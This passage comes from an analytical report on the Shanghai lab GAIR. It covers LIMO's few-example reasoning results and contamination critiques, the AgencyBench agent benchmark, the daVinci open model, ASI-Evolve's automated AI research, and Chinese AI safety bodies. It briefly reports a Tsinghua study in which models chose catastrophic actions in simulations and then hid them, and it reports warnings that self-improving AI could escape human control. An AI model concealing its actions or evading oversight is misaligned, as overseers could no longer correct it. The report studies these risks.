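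Resistance to sycophancy rose by about three points. In one example, the fine-tuned model corrected a prompt's false premise that the Pearl River is China's second-longest river, naming the Yellow River instead. The paper's abstract says that the model became "significantly less susceptible" to sycophancy, but the main text says "slightly", which fits the size of the gain better.

### LIMO

GAIR's best-known result, LIMO, came in February 2025. The name is short for "less is more" in reasoning, and the idea comes from LIMA, the 2023 model that Liu's students had rebuilt in his course. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) proposed that a model that has absorbed enough mathematics in its initial training needs only a few good examples of how to use that knowledge, provided it has room to reason at length.

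The first version of LIMO fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 817 examples. The resulting model scored 57.1% on AIME 2024 and 94.8% on MATH500, according to *Is less more for reasoning?*, a news item from Weights & Biases, which sells software for AI development. A revised version in July used 800 examples and scored 63.3% and 95.6%.

For the revised version, Ye and colleagues started with tens of millions of problems and removed those that a 7-billion-parameter maths model could solve within four attempts. A stronger model, which DeepSeek had distilled from R1, then tried each remaining problem 32 times, and the researchers kept the 2,125 that it solved only one to three times. R1 and two other reasoning models wrote solutions, and the researchers scored these with a formula. Length counted for 30% of the score, words such as "check" and "verify" for 20%, tentative words such as "perhaps"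 for 25%, and connectives such as "therefore" for 25%. The 800 problems with the highest-scoring solutions became the training set.

The team had read many solutions before settling on this formula, but it gives credit for the word "check" whether or not the solution actually checks anything. Three months after Part 2 warned against depending on distillation, LIMO used a form of it, though the paper names the teacher models.

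Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the same Qwen model on larger datasets for comparison, and on smaller and larger selections from their own pool:

| Training set | Examples | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16.5 | 79.4 |
| NuminaMath | 100,000 | 6.5 | 59.2 |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 50.2 | 80.6 |
| LIMO, top 400 | 400 | 57.5 | 94.8 |
| LIMO | 800 | 63.3 | 95.6 |
| LIMO, top 2,000 | 2,000 | 69.6 | 95.8 |

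The LIMO paper mainly compares its dataset with NuminaMath, and training on NuminaMath made the model worse. NuminaMath lacks LIMO's long, self-correcting solutions, so the comparison reflects the style of the solutions as much as their number. OpenThoughts is a fairer comparison because its solutions also came from R1, and the model did clearly better when trained on LIMO.

The results support the claim that a few hundred examples produce most of the gain from fine-tuning, but "less is more" is too strong a summary. Within GAIR's own pool, 2,000 examples did better on AIME than 800. DeepSeek reported a score of 72.6% for its distilled model of the same size, which had trained on about 800,000 examples. The reduction is also only in fine-tuning data, since the teacher models were expensive to train and choosing the problems meant running a 32-billion-parameter model 32 times on every candidate.

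### s1, re-tests and the question of what Qwen had seen

A few days before LIMO, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere released s1, a version of the same Qwen model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples with reasoning from a Google model. It scored 50% on AIME 2024, and 57% when the researchers made it continue by adding "Wait" whenever it would have stopped. The two groups used different teacher models and selection methods but got similar results, so LIMO's result is unlikely to be a fluke. The similarity also suggests that GAIR's particular way of choosing examples was not essential.

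The two projects did share a base model, Qwen2.5, and this has drawn the strongest criticism. Qwen2.5 learned from a huge amount of web text, which may have included the benchmark problems and their answers. In one test, a 7-billion-parameter version completed a partial benchmark question word for word and then solved it, while Meta's Llama-3.1-8B failed to reproduce the rest of the question. Other researchers have improved Qwen's maths scores by rewarding it at random, which does little or nothing for Llama. If Qwen had memorised some of the problems, a little fine-tuning might be helping it recall answers as well as drawing out mathematical skill.

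*LIMO* only partly addresses this. Ye and colleagues checked that their training examples did not overlap with the benchmarks, but that check did not cover Qwen's earlier training data. They added newer tests to reduce the risk. The score on problems from China's 2024 high school mathematics league, for example, rose from 27.3% to 84.2%.

The best evidence against memorization is the 2025 AIME, which took place months after Qwen2.5's release. The project's GitHub page, *LIMO* (GAIR-NLP, 2025), reports that the first version scored 44.6% on it. Memorization cannot explain that result, but the score is 12.5 points below the one for 2024. Leaked problems may have inflated the 2024 score, or the 2025 exam may have been harder.

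LIMO's examples produced weaker results with other base models. Ye and colleagues found that Qwen1.5, an older model of the same size with less mathematics in its training, reached only 9.2% on AIME 2024 after training on them. *Input-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B trained on LIMO's data scored between 2.5% and 9.2% on AIME 2024, depending on the test set-up. Training on a dataset that the study classes as low-quality gave similarly poor AIME scores, though LIMO's data gave clearly better results on easier maths problems.

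Llama's low score does not show which explanation is right, because an 8-billion-parameter model is much smaller than LIMO and size strongly affects the results. With the same 800 examples, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 2.5% on AIME and a 72-billion-parameter one scored 68.3%. GAIR's hypothesis and the critics' objection both predict that LIMO will work best on a base model that has seen a lot of mathematics. They differ over whether the model had also seen the test problems, and only testing it on problems it could not have seen can resolve that.

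Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs to get reliable scores on a test as small as AIME, while the revised LIMO paper averages four. Hochlehnert and colleagues also found that supervised fine-tuning held up better on new benchmarks than many of the reinforcement-learning methods they re-tested, which is good news for GAIR.

### Attention abroad

The American company Weights & Biases published an item on LIMO on 10 February 2025, within a week of the paper's release. Two days earlier, GAIR-NLP had reported that an outside evaluation of the dataset found gains of ten points on AIME 2024 and three on MATH500. The announcement does not name the evaluators.

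In April 2025, Hochlehnert and colleagues, researchers in Tübingen and Cambridge, included LIMO in a list of 21 open reasoning models. The list also included LIMR, a GAIR follow-up that applied the same idea to reinforcement learning by training on a selected fraction of the available problems. The Conference on Language Modeling (COLM), an international venue, accepted the LIMO paper in July. *Input-Time Scaling* used the LIMO dataset in August. By July 2026, LIMO's GitHub page had about 1,100 stars, the site's equivalent of bookmarks.

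This is solid evidence that specialists noticed LIMO and thought it worth testing. It includes no citation count or coverage by an established news outlet, so it shows little about how well known the lab became outside the field. The attention also went to a way of improving mathematical reasoning with few training examples, not to GAIR's work on honesty or safety.

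## Since late 2024: the Shanghai Innovation Institute and the lab's standing in safety work

When Part 2 of the o1 project appeared in November 2024, Liu had a new affiliation with SII, which had opened two months earlier. GAIR's work there has mostly been on agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools), open model training and AI that does AI research.

### A state-backed AI school

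SII trains doctoral students and runs its own research. China's Ministry of Education and the city of Shanghai created it to try out new ways of training top AI specialists (Kankan News, 2026). Its executive vice-president, Ding Xiaodong, says it is not any one university's AI school, according to a Xinhua report carried in 财闻's *上海探索AI人才培养新模式* (2026) ("Shanghai explores a new model for training AI talent"). Thirty-one Chinese universities take part.

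The Shanghai Innovation Institute has more than 80 full-time supervisors and over 800 doctoral students from 45 disciplines, according to *科研作底色 创业焕光彩*, a China Education News profile (Ren and Wang, 2026). Applicants work on real projects at a quarterly selection camp instead of sitting the usual exams. Students can propose research on the same terms as staff, and approved projects receive computing time. According to the profile, Liu spent 350 days of his first year at the institute.

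The city's science commission, STCSM, puts company donations and funding for SII at 500 million yuan, or about $70 million. That figure excludes any funding from the ministry and the city, so it gives little idea of the total budget. SII also encourages its people to start businesses. By July 2026 they had founded 26, with a combined valuation of more than 4 billion yuan, according to People's Daily (2026).

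The authorities expect technical breakthroughs in return. Chen Jining, Shanghai's Communist Party secretary, visited in September 2026 and urged staff and students to serve national strategy, work on core technologies and take on risky basic research. The city government's account of the visit does not mention AI safety. Chen has spoken about safety elsewhere, including at a 2025 meeting with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, but safety does not seem to be his priority for SII.

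### The same people in a new place

Liu still lists SJTU and GAIR as affiliations on the lab's 2026 papers, but he now lists SII instead of Shanghai AI Laboratory, which he listed on the honesty paper. This does not prove that the tie to the laboratory ended, since researchers often name only the institutions that supported a particular piece of work. Two of the 2026 papers also list a Yu Qiao of SII as a co-author, probably the same Yu Qiao who has long been a leading scientist at Shanghai AI Laboratory.

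GAIR is still linked to SJTU. In March 2026, the Shanghai Innovation Institute (SII, 上海创智学院) described it on its news site as a Shanghai Jiao Tong University team.

The move may have brought GAIR closer to the Fudan group. Xipeng Qiu, who co-wrote the honesty paper, is now a full-time supervisor at SII and leads a project there that includes video and audio generation. Sun Tianxiang, a core developer of Fudan's MOSS, joined as an assistant professor in March 2025. Judged by shared personnel, the tie is strong, though researchers at the same institute do not necessarily work on the same projects.

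### Testing agents on long jobs

Evaluation is still one of the lab's main interests. In January 2026, *AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues 2026) introduced a benchmark of 138 tasks in 32 scenarios. Twenty specialists drew the tasks from everyday uses of AI in six areas: games, front-end software, back-end software, general coding, research, and the use of external tools. A separate panel of four had to approve every task unanimously.

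In one scenario, the agent builds the board game Gomoku in five stages, each adding features to the last. A scenario takes about 90 tool calls and a million tokens on average, so a person could not reasonably sit through each run and give feedback. Li and colleagues automated that part:

1. The agent works in its own isolated workspace and hands in its files.
2. A program runs the files in a sandbox (a sealed-off computer environment), clicks through them as a user would, and records the screen.
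3. Scripts or language models score the result against a list of requirements.
4. If the score is below 60%, another model plays the user and explains which requirements the agent missed. The agent then tries again, up to a fixed limit.

Closed models averaged 48.4% and open ones 32.1%. GPT-5.2 scored highest, at 56.5%, and the best open model, GLM-4.6, scored 38.6%. Newer models have since replaced most of these, so the method now matters more than the ranking. Li and colleagues also found that models tend to do best in their own makers' agent software, so a score partly reflects the software as well as the model.

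Claude 4 Sonnet simulated the user and served as a judge, so the scores may have been biased towards the two other Claude models being tested. To check the scoring, four people graded 50 tasks, and their scores agreed closely with the automatic ones (a kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement).

None of the six areas is safety. A high score means that the Gomoku game works, but it does not measure whether the agent would delete the wrong files or break a rule to finish sooner. The sandbox and the simulated user would suit such tests well, so the omission is a missed opportunity for a lab that had tested chatbots for deception in 2024.

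### daVinci and the case for openness

In March 2026 the lab released a language model with 3 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 8 trillion tokens (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *daVinci-LLM*). The first 6 trillion tokens were mainly web text, code and science. The last 2 trillion also included questions paired with answers, which made up 30% of the material at first and 70% by the end.

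They also sorted their data on a ten-level scale by how much processing it had received. The lowest levels cover collecting and filtering text. At the middle levels, a language model cleans up a document or spells out steps its author skipped. The top levels, still largely an aspiration, would have AI systems generate whole simulated worlds as training material. More than 200 controlled experiments tested choices such as the mixture of subjects and the depth of processing.

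According to Qin and colleagues, the model's overall score is comparable to that of OLMo 3 7B, an open American model more than twice its size. In its announcement, SII went further and promised to reveal how a model with 3 billion parameters beat one with 7 billion. The model may score well partly because its training ended with questions and answers, the format many tests use.

Qin and colleagues argue for openness on the grounds that few groups can both afford to train large models and explain how they did it. Commercial pressure keeps companies from explaining their methods, while university researchers, who are free to do so, lack the money for training. Qin and colleagues think they have both the money and the freedom, and should therefore publish the whole process. They released their processed data, training logs, failed experiments and copies of the model saved throughout training.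 Their comparison table rates daVinci as more open than Llama 3, Qwen 3, YuLan and OLMo 3. The lab chose the categories for this table, as it did for the 2024 transparency index, and ranked first in both.

This is mainly an argument about good science, but it also applies to safety to some extent. Qin and colleagues argue that what a model learns in its first round of training is hard to overcome later. If that is true of behaviour as well as ability, researchers need to see the first round to understand why a model misbehaves, and the saved copies would let them find when a habit appeared.

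The usual objection is that nobody can recall a model after release. For a 3-billion-parameter model this hardly matters, because much stronger open models already exist. It matters more for China's best models. Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety, devoted an issue of its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, to the question in September 2026. The case for publishing data and failed experiments is stronger than for publishing every capable system, and daVinci mostly supports the first case.

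### AI that does AI research

The lab's most ambitious project, and the one closest to what safety researchers fear, automates AI research. *ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works in a loop. In each round, a language model reads a selection of notes from human research papers and records of the system's past experiments, then writes a new program and its reasons for trying it. The system runs and scores the program. Another component reads the full logs, works out what helped or hurt, and stores a short report for later rounds.

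Xu and colleagues applied this to model architecture (the internal design of a model), the cleaning of training data, and the algorithm for reinforcement learning. The best results were:

| What the system designed | Measure | Human-made comparison | AI-designed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Benchmark average | 51.04 (DeltaNet), 51.38 (Mamba2) | 52.01 |
| Data cleaning | Average of 18 benchmarks | 40.17 (original data), 42.42 (DCLM) | 44.13 |
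| Learning algorithm | AIME 2024 | 20.00 (GRPO) | 31.67 |

The architecture search ran for 1,773 rounds. It tested designs in models of about 20 million parameters, scaled the promising ones up to 340 million, and found 105 that beat DeltaNet, an existing efficient design. The researchers then trained five of these at 1.3 billion parameters. The best beat DeltaNet by 0.97 points. The paper correctly describes this as nearly three times the gain of Mamba2, a leading human design, but Mamba2's gain was only 0.34 points, and one of the five AI designs scored below Mamba2.

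This appears to be the same search that GAIR announced in July 2025 as "AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery", which also reported 1,773 experiments. The title refers to the program that beat a Go champion in 2016 with moves no expert expected, but a one-point improvement in small models is a much smaller achievement.

The data result looks more reliable because the team trained 3-billion-parameter models from scratch on each dataset, but much of the rise came from a few tests. On MMLU, for example, the score rose from 27.5%, barely above guessing, to 46.1%. The gain on AIME is three or four problems out of 30, which could be noise, though Xu and colleagues report statistically significant gains across subjects for three of the learning algorithms.

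Xu and colleagues call the whole "a coherent, end-to-end closed loop for AI self-improvement". People still chose the goals, the starting papers and the scoring, and the experiments improved small models other than the one doing the research. Nearly half of the 105 successful architectures drew on the human papers, and they classed only 6.6% as novel. The system usefully speeds up parts of AI research, but it falls well short of rebuilding itself.

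Others at SII are also working on automated research. In February 2026, a company founded by Sun Tianxiang ran a research system called FARS, which proposed 244 hypotheses and wrote 100 papers in about nine and a half days. The number of papers alone does not indicate their quality.

Some senior Chinese scientists consider this direction dangerous. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, argued that AI was already showing a capacity for self-improvement. Once it controlled its own training, he said, it could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He also warned that rushing to deploy AI would probably weaken human oversight. Zheng had briefed China's top leaders on AI that April (Concordia AI, *Special Edition*, 2025). The subject came up again during the 2026 conference at Concordia AI's forum,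 whose speakers included Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory.

The abstract and introduction of *ASI-Evolve* do not address this worry. Xu and colleagues single out one limitation of the architecture search, which is that the new designs may run slowly on real hardware. Their system is probably too limited to be dangerous in itself, but they have published the code and hope that AI will speed up every foundational stage of AI development. A paper with that aim ought to discuss the consequences of achieving it.

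### Safety work by the neighbours

Shanghai AI Laboratory treats the same possibility as a risk to measure. At the 2025 conference it presented a framework, written with Concordia AI, for managing severe risks. The framework sets red lines that a model must not cross and early-warning signs that come before them. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, manipulation, deception, self-replication, collusion between AI systems and "uncontrolled autonomous AI R&D". An accompanying report tested 18 leading models against these limits.

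GAIR's researchers set the goals and time limits for their system, so "uncontrolled" may not describe it. Still, the laboratory is trying to find out when automated research becomes dangerous, while GAIR is trying to make it work better. Both kinds of work can reasonably go on in Shanghai, provided that the researchers improving automated research pay attention to what is learned about its dangers.

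The laboratory's other safety projects include one that uses mathematical proof to check code written by AI agents and another that trains a reasoning model with reinforcement learning aimed at safety. Both follow from Zhou's "45-degree law", the principle that safety should advance in proportion to capability.

SII also does some safety work. In February 2026 it announced a method, developed with Fudan, to make agents think before they act without getting in the user's way. SII argued that a chatbot's mistake may be only a wrong sentence, whereas an agent can operate tools and computers. The institute has also built a set of safety tools for agents. According to SII's news site, Qiu's team released a framework in September 2025 for tracing how a model reaches an answer. In one case it showed that a model was reading 9.11 and 9.8 as chapter numbers in a book. The researchers say it can also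 be used to intervene in the model's reasoning.

AI safety is a familiar topic at the Shanghai Innovation Institute (SII) but a small part of its output. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns on AI risk, spoke there about frontier AI safety in May 2025, and SII reported a full hall. Of the 14 research items on its site from 2 February to 27 March 2026, only the agent project with Fudan is about safety. At least four of the others come from GAIR and cover daVinci, video generation, data cleaning and training environments for coding agents.

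Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) describes an experiment by a Tsinghua team outside Minlie Huang's CoAI group, which put 12 models acting as agents through 14,400 simulated decisions in high-stakes scenarios such as war and pandemics. Many chose catastrophic actions without any malicious prompting and then tried to hide them, and models that reasoned better were often more dangerous. GAIR's early honesty work left this kind of question open, and its agent benchmark does not test for such behavior.

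### Missing from the lists

The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, is China's main organisation for dealing with foreign AI safety institutes. GAIR, SII and SJTU are not among the eight founding members named by Concordia AI: Peking and Tsinghua universities, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of AI, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and two government-affiliated think tanks.

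This is weaker evidence than it may seem. SII was only five months old at the time, a single university lab would be an unusual member, and Fudan is missing too, despite its work on Flames. The association does little safety research itself. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that its main role is to represent China abroad. Its address and telephone number are Tsinghua's, and membership probably has as much to do with political connections as with research. Several members test models for dangerous abilities, although Singer and colleagues say the quality of these tests is sometimes unclear.

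In the Shanghai Consensus of July 2025, individual signatories warned that future AI systems might deceive people and escape human control, and called for red lines that other countries could verify. Concordia AI's partial list of signatories includes Hinton, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan of Tsinghua, and researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory. Liu is not on it, but he could still have signed.

Published research is a fairer test of an academic lab. Concordia AI, which also publishes the annual survey *State of AI Safety in China*, picked out seven technical safety papers from the first quarter of 2025. Two had authors at SJTU, but Concordia AI does not credit either to GAIR. One presents a method for training models to tell legitimate chemistry questions from dangerous ones. The other, written mainly with Shanghai AI Laboratory, presents a defense for chatbots against attacks spread over several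 messages.

The lab still works on some of the concerns of its early papers. "When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly", a more recent paper on GAIR's Hugging Face profile, is about models that misreport data from tables. Its subject is accuracy, which is closer to the fact-checking work of 2023 than to research on whether people can keep control of an AI system.
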